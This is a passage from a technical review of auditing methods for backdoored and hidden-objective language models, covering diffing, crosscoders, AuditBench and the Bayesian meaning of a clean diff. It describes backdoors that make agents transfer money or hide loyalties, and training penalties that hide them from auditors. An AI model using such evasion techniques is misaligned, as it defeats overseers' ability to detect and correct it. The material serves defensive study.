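| Whales, string trigger | 1 / 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 13,983 / 22,457 | 1 / 8,582 / 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 / 4 / 44 | 1,540 / 1,353 / 674 | 895 / 382 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 3 / 2 | 6,568 / 3,527 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 4,225 / 714 |
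| Whales, classical music | 4 / 3 / 730 | 61 / 2,012 / 20,617 | 1 / 274 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 / 1 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 2,864 / 1,477 | 116 / 31,740 / 1,641 |

The weight method put a target word in its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th.

Diff Mining did about as well on three of the ordinary backdoors. The first whale model never mentioned whales in response to ordinary prompts, but its training had raised the probability of the word enough for Diff Mining to rank it first. The no-trace training removed that signal, and the word's rank fell from 1 to 8,582 with Diff Mining and from 131 to 13,983 with the Activation Difference Lens. The weight method still ranked a whale word first. The no-trace versions hid exactly the words used for scoring, so this attacker knew what the auditor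 would search for. Other words connected with the behaviour may still have stood out.

Other changes hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods instead. In two more versions of the whale model, the backdoor still worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but the weight method's rank fell from 1 to 101 in one and to 261 in the other. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to run methods from both families. They did not test a model that used both kinds of evasion.

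### Why a good rank is not a detection

Computing these ranks requires knowing the target word in advance, so they are not detection rates. The experimenters chose the target words by having each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, then looking for words that one used much more than the other. This method requires knowing the trigger. A real auditor has to notice the relevant word in a long list.

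The weight method's list for the first whale model starts with "whale", so an auditor could easily spot the objective. When the experimenters read the same directions with the simpler logit lens, the highest-ranked whale word came 28th, and the first ten entries were uninformative tokens such as "for", "s" and "in". An auditor who skimmed only the top of that list would have missed the objective, although the experiment would still have recorded a good rank of 28 out of 72,558.

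Hindsight also makes it easier to choose a layer. The Activation Difference Lens ranked a whale word first in at least one layer, but the median rank across layers was 2,417. An auditor who does not know the word cannot tell which layer to rely on.

An auditor checking a removal has an advantage here, because somebody has already found the objective. In the purchasing example, the auditor knows the supplier's name and can look up its rank directly, but still has to decide which ranks are suspicious.

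The matched controls, which saw the same prompts but learned normal answers, show why that is difficult. For the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, the weight method ranked a refusal word first, which looks like a perfect detection, but it also ranked a refusal word second in the control. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which the training caused with or without a backdoor. Diff Mining did worse on the version with all weights trained, ranking a refusal word 895th with the backdoor and 5th without it.

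Suppose an auditor knew the target words and raised an alarm whenever one ranked in the top ten. The weight method would catch 11 of the 12 backdoored models and raise a false alarm on one of the six controls. Diff Mining would catch three of the 12, all ordinary versions, and also raise one false alarm. The Activation Difference Lens would catch none and raise no false alarms. This comparison is a little unfair to the lens because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out two steps its inventors use, steering the model and having an AI agent interpret the results.

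A looser cut-off would admit results that mean nothing. If a ranking of $N$ tokens were random, the best of $k$ target words would on average come at rank

$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}.$$

The Musk backdoor had 12 target words, so a random ranking would put the best one at about rank 5,600. The Activation Difference Lens put it at 2,209, but the control did better, at 1,477, so beating chance here is not evidence that the lens detected the backdoor.

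The same problem affects the search for triggers. When Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked possible triggers using the reading matrices, the correct word or topic ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors, and between first and third in their controls. The triggers for the two backdoors with longer trigger strings ranked 811th and 112th, so an auditor would probably have missed them.

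Even these controls are a fairly easy test for false alarms, because none was trained for a legitimate task involving whales. A model fine-tuned for a marine museum would probably rank whale words as high as the backdoored one did. A purchasing model legitimately trained on information about its suppliers would cause a similar false alarm.

Other features of the experiment probably make the miss rates look too low. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a real attack they might be a tiny fraction of a large and mostly useful training run, and the strongest weight changes would then reflect the useful training. The experimenters trained each backdoor only once, in one model. The results also depend on settings that an auditor has to choose without knowing which will work. The weight method ranked "hate" second with 16 word lists per layer, but 866th with only one.

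### Crosscoders

A crosscoder misses a difference between two models if it learns no separate feature for that difference, and it reports a false difference if it labels a shared feature as exclusive to one model.

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real language models, so it is hard to count how many a diff misses or wrongly reports. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* avoids this problem by using artificial data. The researchers invented 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and generated activations for two imaginary models that shared all but 102 of them, with 51 exclusive to each model. They then trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations. A concept counted as found if some feature had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8.

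All three crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, so an auditor who stops training too early will miss differences. The design that reserves some features for each model found the most exclusive concepts. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the usual situation with a real model. In most cases it also had more false positives, some of which were shared concepts mislabeled as exclusive, while others matched no concept. The experimenters argue that the extra false positives are worth accepting in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

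Their false-positive rate is the share of supposedly exclusive features that turn out not to be exclusive. An auditor can use it to estimate how many leads will be false, but to interpret a diff they need to know how often a model without an implant would be flagged, which this rate doesn't measure.

The same work shows how much chance affects the results for real models. The experimenters compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B in five training runs, varying the random seed and the number of reserved features. All five runs found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Four found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, and only two or three found each of the narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan. An auditor who trained a single crosscoder could easily have missed these. In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model,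 each model had 6,554 reserved features. Most features that the method labels exclusive do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

Those models came from different developers and differ a great deal. An auditor checking whether an objective was removed compares two closely related models, and in preliminary experiments the method had trouble distinguishing a base model from its own fine-tune.

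In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed a crosscoder for comparing closely related models. During training, it must predict the difference between the two models' activations using only the features that are not shared. They tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Six gave harmful advice, two believed false facts, one preferred cats because of training on number sequences, and one hid a secret word in a guessing game. They counted a method as successful if it produced a feature that was active on relevant text and changed the relevant behaviour when amplified or reduced.

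| Method | Models where it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

(For the version with 200 active features, the paper lists five successes but counts four.)

Kassem and colleagues describe the last three results as false-positive rates of 40%, 60% and 60%. In the usual terminology these are miss rates, because each is the share of models in which the method failed to find a planted change. Likewise, the paper's "0% method-level false positives" for the Delta-Crosscoder means that it never missed a planted change, not that it never raised a false alarm.

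The test for false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature is equally strong in both models, all the non-shared features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect. This shows that the method does not report differences between identical models. But this is the easiest possible test, because a cleaned checkpoint always differs from its base. When the models did differ, the experimenters examined the top three features for each, and in most cases only the first affected the behaviour.

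In the ten successes, the experimenters also had the advantage of knowing what they were looking for. Where possible, they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. In a separate test, an AI grader saw a feature's texts and its steered answers but did not know what the model had learned. It identified the guessing game perfectly. For the model that preferred cats, it did worse than an agent that used the Activation Difference Lens and could ask the model follow-up questions.

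Minder and colleagues measured how often training artefacts make shared features look exclusive to one model. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder trained with the original penalty labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were not. With BatchTopK training, most of the features given this label really were exclusive to the chat model.

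They also found a source of misses that no check on individual features can reveal. They ran the later layers of the chat model on activations from the base model, added the chat model's features, and measured how much closer this brought the output to that of the real chat model. Adding every feature in the dictionary shrank the gap by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured, but by only 59% over whole responses. The rest of the difference lay in the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct.

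### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can produce the right evidence without the auditor recognising it. The best measurements of this come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty. They implanted each one in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. For models that had learned from documents, the stronger method reduced the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

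The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool, and an audit succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. With chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%, so the auditor still missed the behaviour in 42% of audits.

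The five tools that look inside the model did less well. They were sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, "activation oracles" that describe activations in words, and two kinds of steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. Where the training against confession was stronger, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent perform worse. Steering the model towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

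Some tools did much better on particular behaviours than on average. With chat alone, the agent never identified opposition to AI regulation in one group of models, but with activation oracles it did 88% of the time. Sparse autoencoders also helped with this behaviour, because the features active on generic prompts included some about AI governance. The secret loyalty was one of the behaviours that the agent often failed to bring out by chatting, so evidence from inside the model matters more there.

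None of these tools compares two checkpoints, so AuditBench does not give miss rates for diffs, though somebody could use the collection to measure them because the base model is public. The gap between what a tool shows and what an auditor concludes from it also applies to diffs. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools without the agent as well, by checking whether their output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent, which used them too rarely, followed false leads, or saw the right evidence and did not recognise it. The ranks in the backdoor experiment measure much the same thing as the test without the agent, so a top-ten rank is closer to an upper limit on what an auditor would find than to an estimate of it.

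### Active implants and suppressed ones

Nearly all of these models had active implants. The backdoors still responded to their triggers, and the AuditBench models still showed the behaviours they would not disclose. Petrowitsch and colleagues call their no-trace versions "suppress" variants, but the backdoors in them remained active. The no-trace version of the classical-music model still mentioned whales in response to 80% of test questions about classical music.

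The guessing-game model is a slightly closer comparison, since it was trained not to reveal a word. Amplifying the features that Kassem and colleagues found did not make it reveal the word, "gold", but the texts that most strongly activated one of those features contained it many times. A feature can therefore expose information that a model's outputs do not. But concealment was itself the trained behaviour here, and nothing had been removed.

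The only diffs of models after a removal are Zhong and Raghunathan's, which compared three models before and after unlearning. Their monitor had to detect the removal, so the completions it failed to flag are misses only in that sense. No equivalent of the base checkpoint existed, because the models had learned the unwanted knowledge in their original training.

None of these experiments therefore measures how often a comparison of base and cleaned checkpoints misses what remains of an implant. The miss rate is probably higher than for active implants. Removal training suppresses the words and actions of the known objective, much as the no-trace training suppressed the words that auditors would look for. The methods that rely on ordinary text failed after the no-trace training. The weight method still worked, but after a removal it must also distinguish what remains of the implant from the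 changes that the removal made. A developer can measure the effect by planting a similar objective in a spare copy of the model, suppressing it and running the same diff.

### The undetectability theorem

Better methods might lower these miss rates, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Both results concern auditors with limited computing power, so they do not rule out detection by a search too long to run in practice.

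The first result applies to any classifier $h$. An attacker can build a second classifier $\tilde{h}$ that gives the same answer as $h$ on every input except those that carry a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor may run both classifiers on as many inputs as they like, but no efficient method gives them more than a negligible chance of finding an input $x$ for which $h(x) \neq \tilde{h}(x)$. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that secure digital signatures exist.

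This covers an auditor who holds the base model but only compares outputs, so a method like Diff Mining would find no difference on ordinary inputs. An auditor who inspects the model's internals is not covered, because the mechanism that checks the signature has to be somewhere in the model.

The second result is about auditors who can look inside. Let $h$ now be a network from honest training and $\tilde{h}$ one from training that the attacker has tampered with. For any efficient test $D$ that receives the complete network and its training data and answers 1 for "backdoored",

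$$\left|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$. The test therefore flags a model almost equally often whether or not it has a backdoor.

The proof covers only two simple kinds of network, both with a layer of random weights. For random Fourier feature networks, it assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard, which follows from common assumptions in lattice-based cryptography. For networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, it assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving a few variables in noisy data. The result does not apply directly to language models, because they have many layers and nearly all their weights are trained.

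The result also does not cover an auditor who has the base checkpoint. The test $D$ receives one network and must determine where it came from. Giving $D$ a separately trained honest network would not help, since it could train one itself. A base checkpoint is more informative because the suspect model started from those weights. In the proof, the attacker tampers with the random weights, and an auditor with a trusted copy of the originals would see the substitution immediately.

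*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) extends cryptographic backdoors to transformers. The cryptography hides the trigger, which an auditor cannot feasibly find even with full access to the weights. Comparing the model with its base could still reveal that someone had changed it. After fine-tuning, though, the auditor expects the weights to differ and has to work out what the changes do, and neither theorem establishes how hard that is.

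## How much a clean diff should change the auditor's confidence

Before running a diff, an auditor has some idea of how likely the removal is to have left residue. A clean diff should usually lower that probability, and Bayes' rule gives the amount.

Let $R$ mean that residue is present, $E$ that the removal erased the objective, and $C$ that the diff is clean. Leftover weight changes that give the model no head start count as erasure here, so exactly one of $R$ and $E$ is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each after a clean diff:

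$$P(R \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(C)}, \qquad P(E \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(C)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(C)$:

$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(E \mid C)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(E)} \times \frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C \mid E)}.$$

The left side is the odds of residue after the diff, and $P(R)/P(E)$ is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If residue is present, a clean diff is a miss, which has probability $1 - s$ for a method with sensitivity $s$. If the objective is gone, a clean diff means that the method raised no false alarm, which has probability $1 - f$ for a false-alarm rate $f$. So

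$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

### An invented example

Suppose the developer in the purchasing example thinks there is a 40% chance that the removal left residue, and that the diff raises a false alarm on 10% of models that no longer have the objective. These numbers and the sensitivities below are invented.

With a sensitivity of 90%, the odds of residue fall from 2/3 to $2/3 \times 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.074$, which is a probability of about 7%. With a sensitivity of 30%, they fall only to $2/3 \times 0.7/0.9 \approx 0.52$, or about 34%.

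Suppose 400 of 1,000 cleaned models still have residue, and the diff comes out clean for 540 of the 600 erased models. At 90% sensitivity, it also comes out clean for 40 models with residue, so 40 of the 580 clean results are wrong. At 30% sensitivity, 280 of 820 clean results are wrong.

The table gives the probability of residue after a clean diff for other starting points, still with a 10% false-alarm rate.

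| Probability before the diff | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 40% | 7% | 23% | 34% |
| 80% | 31% | 64% | 76% |

A developer who starts with an 80% estimate that residue remains, perhaps because similar removals have mostly failed, should still estimate a 31% chance after a clean result from a very good method. To lower the estimate from 40% to 1% with a single clean diff, the method would need a sensitivity of about 98.6%.

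The false-alarm rate matters much less than sensitivity, provided it is low. At 30% sensitivity, eliminating false alarms would only lower the probability that residue remains from 34% to 32%. But if the method raises an alarm equally often with and without residue, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a clean diff should not change the auditor's confidence.

### Which sensitivity to use

The difference between 7% and 34% comes entirely from the choice of sensitivity. Published sensitivities are mostly for active implants, and the best of them are high. After a removal, though, the auditor has usually checked that the known behaviour has stopped, which would have revealed a fully active implant that responds to the known trigger. If anything remains, it is probably suppressed, so $1-s$ has to be the probability of missing a suppressed implant, which nobody has yet measured.

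The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, illustrates the general form of this mistake with swans. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the hypothesis that 90% are white over that one by an infinite ratio, but it hardly tests 90% against 30% or 50%. Similarly, a clean diff can strongly favour erasure over an active implant without testing erasure against suppression. Rubin (2025) notes that on Mayo's account low error rates are not enough, because they must also be relevant to the inference at hand.

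Some residue may still be active, for example under a second trigger that nobody has tried. Suppose half the possible cases of residue are active, with a sensitivity of 90%, and the other half are suppressed implants, with a sensitivity of 30%. The average sensitivity is 60%, and a clean diff lowers the developer's probability of residue from 40% to 23%. It also raises the share of suppressed implants among the possible residue cases from half to seven eighths, because it mostly rules out active residue, which is easier to find.

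### What ten successes out of ten establish

Suppose the developer tests the diff on ten positive controls, which are spare copies of the model with an objective planted and then suppressed, and the diff finds all ten. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the copies are independent, the probability of $n$ finds in a row is $(1-m)^n$. The upper limit of $m$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

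$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the diff detects ten out of ten positive controls, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 26%. To lower that limit to 5%, the developer needs 59 positive controls without a miss, or 93 with one miss. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 without a miss.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied this calculation to surgery. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. For more than about 30 cases, they recommend the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit at roughly $3/n$.

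The usual formula for error bars estimates the standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ tests as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is zero when every test succeeds, so ten finds out of ten appear to prove perfect sensitivity. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on the theorem for fewer than a few hundred data points.

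If the developer uses the 26% upper limit as the miss rate in the invented example, the probability of residue after a clean diff is 16%. This figure is cautious, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits in further calculations can backfire. It recommends being candid rather than conservative, which means stating what the analyst believed about the rate before the test and then updating that belief. The developer should therefore use Bayes' rule with the average of the miss rates they still consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

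That average depends heavily on the starting belief. If the developer considered every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible, ten finds bring the average down to 1/12, or 8%, and a clean diff then leaves a 6% chance of residue. If the developer instead expected suppressed implants to be hard to find, as strongly as if seven out of ten earlier ones had been missed, the average after ten finds is $7/20$, or 35%, and a clean diff leaves a 21% chance. Ten test models are too few to settle the disagreement between these two starting beliefs.

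### Test models built alike

All these figures assume that the positive controls are independent draws from the implants the auditor might face, which is rarely true of test models. The best method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested gave a top-ten rank in 11 of 12 settings, but those settings used only five backdoors. If the 12 were independent, one miss would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 34%. If versions of the same backdoor tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from five models, and even five successes out of five would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

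Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem for test questions. Reading tests often include many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets several wrong. If the answers about each passage are perfectly correlated, each passage counts as one observation. In real results on DROP, a reading test, Miller found that accounting for this correlation roughly tripled the standard error. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

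A standard approximation gives the effective number of test models. If $n$ models come in groups of $k$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

AuditBench has 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours in four ways. A diff that found the implanted behaviour in all 56 would have a miss rate of at most 5% if the results were independent. If the four results for each behaviour were perfectly correlated ($\rho = 1$), the 56 models would count as 14 and the limit would be 19%.

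This correction still covers only the resemblance between models with the same behaviour. Audit success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. Sheshadri and colleagues report that audits succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged over tools, on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The average fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. They warn that a benchmark built around one training method can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. If the developer makes 59 positive controls with one recipe and the attacker used another, finding all 59 limits the miss rate only for the developer's recipe, and adding more controls made the same way would not change that.

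### Methods that share a blind spot

An auditor who gets clean results from two methods will want to multiply their likelihood ratios. This is correct only if the methods fail independently. The probability that both miss the residue is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}),$$

and the last factor can be close to 1.

If two methods each have 60% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, two clean results lower the probability of residue from 40% to 12%. If the second method always gives the same result as the first, the probability falls only to 23%, the same as with one method.

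Clean results from Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens are probably not independent evidence, because both methods depend on the traces that an implant leaves on ordinary text. A clean result from a weight-based method would add more, because that method fails for different reasons.

### Tuning the removal until the diff is clean

A developer naturally uses the diff while removing the objective. If the supplier's name appears in the diff, the developer trains the model further and runs the diff again. This can make the final result worthless as evidence, depending on what happens between the runs.

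The worst case is training directly against the diff. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this deliberately to make their no-trace models. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss, $\text{CE}$, on prompts without the trigger:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE} + 0.1 \cdot \max\left(0,\; \log p - \log 10^{-6}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a chosen set of words. The penalty pushes $p$ down until it reaches one in a million. With the whale backdoors, this was enough to hide the word from Diff Mining while leaving the backdoors active.

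A well-meaning developer who keeps training until the supplier's name drops out of the diff applies similar pressure by hand. If training continues until the diff is clean, regardless of what remains in the weights, then $P(C \mid R)$ and $P(C \mid E)$ are both 1, and the clean diff is no evidence of whether the objective was removed. A more pessimistic prior does not fix this. Mayo argues that when researchers find a hypothesis by searching their data, the search harms the test's ability to find errors, and lowering one's belief in the hypothesis misidentifies the problem. The auditor should therefore adjust the diff's sensitivity rather than the prior. A diff that was not used in the tuning may keep more of its evidential value.

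The case is different if the developer goes back to the implanted checkpoint after each alarm and tries a fresh removal. Suppose that each attempt independently has a 40% chance of leaving residue, and that the diff has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. Then the first attempt to pass has a 7% chance of residue, however many failed before it, because the developer discards the failed attempts.

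Real attempts are seldom independent, because they usually share the same training examples. If those examples don't cover part of the loyalty, every attempt may leave the same residue. In the extreme case, either all the attempts leave residue or none do. Then, if the diff's errors are independent between attempts, each alarm multiplies the odds of residue by $0.9/0.1 = 9$ and each clean diff divides them by 9. After one alarm and one clean diff, the probability of residue is back at 40%. After two alarms and one clean diff, it is 86%.

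### Stopping at the first clean method

The auditor can create the same problem by trying different methods on one model. Suppose four methods each have 90% sensitivity, a 10% false-alarm rate and independent errors. The auditor runs them in turn, dismisses any alarm as a side effect of the removal training, and stops at the first clean result. If residue is present, the chance that at least one method comes out clean is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, compared with 10% for a single method. Someone who learns only that the auditor eventually obtained a clean diff should therefore lower their probability of residue from 40% to 19%, not to the 7% that a single test would justify. If the methods have 30% sensitivity, a clean result is almost certain whether or not residue is present, and the probability stays at about 40%.

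Mayo gives the example of a medical trial that finds no benefit from a treatment, after which the researcher searches through groups of patients until one seems to have improved. The researcher is looking for an effect and the auditor for the lack of one, but both have given themselves many chances to get the result they want. The auditor can avoid this by reporting every method they ran, so that the alarms count as evidence too.

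An auditor can stop after one method gives a clean result without misleading anyone, but they can claim only the update that method supports, not the larger one that running other methods might have justified.

### Absence of evidence

People often respond to a clean result by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Altman and Bland (1995) used that sentence as the title of a paper on medical trials that doctors called "negative" because they had found no statistically significant difference between treatments. Many of these trials were too small to detect one. In a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, the investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If a worthwhile difference existed, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result, yet the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

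That trial had a sensitivity of 5%. A test at the usual 5% significance level also has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so the trial's negative result had a likelihood ratio of about $0.95/0.95 = 1$ and provided no evidence.

Altman and Bland ask researchers to report the size of an effect with a confidence interval. In their example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. An auditor who records only "clean" could lose evidence in the same way. If several methods each rank the supplier's name a little higher than in the matched controls, no single result may stand out, but together they could be informative, so the auditor should report the ranks.

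In a 2009 paper on absence of evidence, the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the slogan cannot be literally true, and that its sensible meaning is that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence. The probabilistic argument is short. The probability of residue before the diff is an average of its probabilities after each possible result:

$$P(R) = P(R \mid \text{alarm})\,P(\text{alarm}) + P(R \mid C)\,P(C).$$

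If an alarm would raise the probability of residue, a clean diff must lower it, because the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the auditor's original probability. The two changes can differ in size. In the invented example, at 30% sensitivity, an alarm raises the probability from 40% to 67%, while a clean diff lowers it to 34%. The alarm changes it more because alarms are rare with such a method and the auditor already expected a clean result.

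On Mayo's view, data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a result that fit it less well had the hypothesis been false. A diff with 30% sensitivity fails the second condition, so a clean result slightly lowers the probability of residue but is not good evidence of erasure. A diff with 90% sensitivity to suppressed implants could meet that condition, provided nobody had tuned the removal against the diff.

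A negative result can also be a severe test of one claim but not of a stronger one. Mayo gives the example of testing whether the average temperature of a body of water is above 150 degrees, with a standard error of one degree. Suppose the measured average is 151, which is not significantly above 150. If the true average were 153, the measurement would have come out above 151 about 98% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the average is below 153. It is much weaker evidence that the average is below 151.5, because a true average of 151.5 would have produced a measurement above 151 only about 69% of the time. Similarly, a clean diff may give an auditor good evidence against residue as strong as that in the positive controls, but little evidence against fainter residue.

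If a diff has low sensitivity, Altman and Bland would not let the developer call the objective erased, Sober would allow a small reduction in the probability of residue, and Mayo would say that the claim of erasure has not passed a severe test. All of them would advise the developer to keep treating residue as a real possibility.

Mayo and the Bayesians she criticises, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, disagree when the developer repeats the removal from scratch until a diff is clean. Mayo judges a result by the whole procedure that produced it, and this procedure was certain to end in a clean diff. The Bayesians hold that once the data are in, the evidence is the same however severe the test was. On their view, the final model has a 7% chance of residue. That figure is right if the attempts are independent and the developer knows both the diff's sensitivity and how often removal fails.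 In practice, the developer is partly guessing the 40% failure rate, and every alarm is a reason to raise it. A careful Bayesian would therefore also count the failed attempts, and needs the developer's record of them as much as Mayo does.

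## What can remain in a model after the behaviour is gone

How often a diff misses residue depends on what the residue is. To act on a backdoor, a model has to recognise the trigger, connect it to an action and carry out that action. Removal training can stop the behaviour by breaking any one of these steps or by adding something that blocks the result. Any step it doesn't break may remain in the weights.

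### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of what later training does to a backdoor. The study used Qwen3-8B as an agent, a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The triggered actions included transferring money, changing a password and deleting a folder of login keys.

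Huang and colleagues studied a defence for a developer who suspects a backdoor but knows neither its trigger nor its action. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, hoping that it overwrites the first. The developer then trains the second one away, hoping that this also removes anything left of the first. In the experiments, the two backdoors always had different triggers and different actions.

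The training examples also taught the model to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", whenever a trigger appeared. The experimenters could therefore measure whether the model recognised a trigger separately from whether it acted on it.

A second backdoor was planted in 115 experiments and failed to take hold in 15 of them. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor in the other 100.

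| Outcome | Definition | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Action on under 5% of triggered prompts, phrase on under half | 56 |
| Rerouted | Action on at most 5%, phrase on at least half | 19 |
| Partly survived | Anything in between | 10 |
| Persisted | Action on at least half | 15 |

"Erased" describes only behaviour here. A backdoor would count as erased even if the model still wrote the phrase on 40% of triggered prompts, and Huang and colleagues did not retrain the models to see whether the backdoors came back early. The only pattern they found in the outcomes was that the original backdoor never persisted when both backdoors had the same kind of trigger, such as two languages.

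Huang and colleagues carried out the second step, training the new backdoor away, in 40 runs. In 35 of these, the original backdoor then worked on less than 5% of triggered prompts. They conclude that the whole procedure removes almost all surviving backdoors. This may be optimistic, because relatively few of the original backdoors in those runs had fully persisted through the first step.

The way the attacker writes the training examples also affects whether a backdoor survives defensive training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived with success rates of 54% to 77% and planted them again using examples from a different AI model. Before defensive training, the new versions worked on every triggered prompt, as the originals had, but the training erased four of the five. A developer's positive control can therefore behave exactly like the attacker's implant and still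 be much easier to remove.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 36% of them. They also tested what happens when a developer knows one trigger and trains that backdoor away directly. This removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models. The survivors were unevenly spread. Training away the internet-address trigger helped least, and in one model a French-language backdoor that sent money still worked every time afterwards. Bouger and colleagues saw a similarly uneven spread among their eight backdoors.

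The defence can fail completely in other kinds of model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried it on a retriever, a model that picks documents for a search system. The defender's own trigger worked on every example checked after planting and on none after unlearning, but the original backdoor persisted. Removing a known backdoor is therefore unreliable evidence that an unknown one is gone.

### The model still recognises the trigger

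A model can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. In three of the models, Huang and colleagues trained the second backdoor away with examples in which the model acknowledged the trigger and then declined to act. The model stopped acting on the trigger but still produced the acknowledging phrase 100% of the time. Because the examples taught this behaviour, the result shows only that recognition and action can be separated. The 19 rerouted cases are better evidence that they separate in practice, because nobody had trained the model to keep recognising the original trigger.

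Huang and colleagues also looked for recognition inside a model whose behaviour was normal again. The original backdoor transferred money when the user's internet address fell in a certain range. After the full procedure, the model did the user's task properly even with such an address. When they applied the Jacobian lens at the start of its answer, words from the normal answer dominated the final layers, but words connected with the backdoor still appeared among the top ten in earlier layers.

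This example comes from one model, so it can't show how common such residue is. Before the removal, backdoor words were prominent in the same model's middle layers even when the address was harmless, so their presence afterwards does not prove that the model detected the trigger. Huang and colleagues also computed the lens from the backdoor and removal examples instead of ordinary text, which may have made it more likely to return such words.

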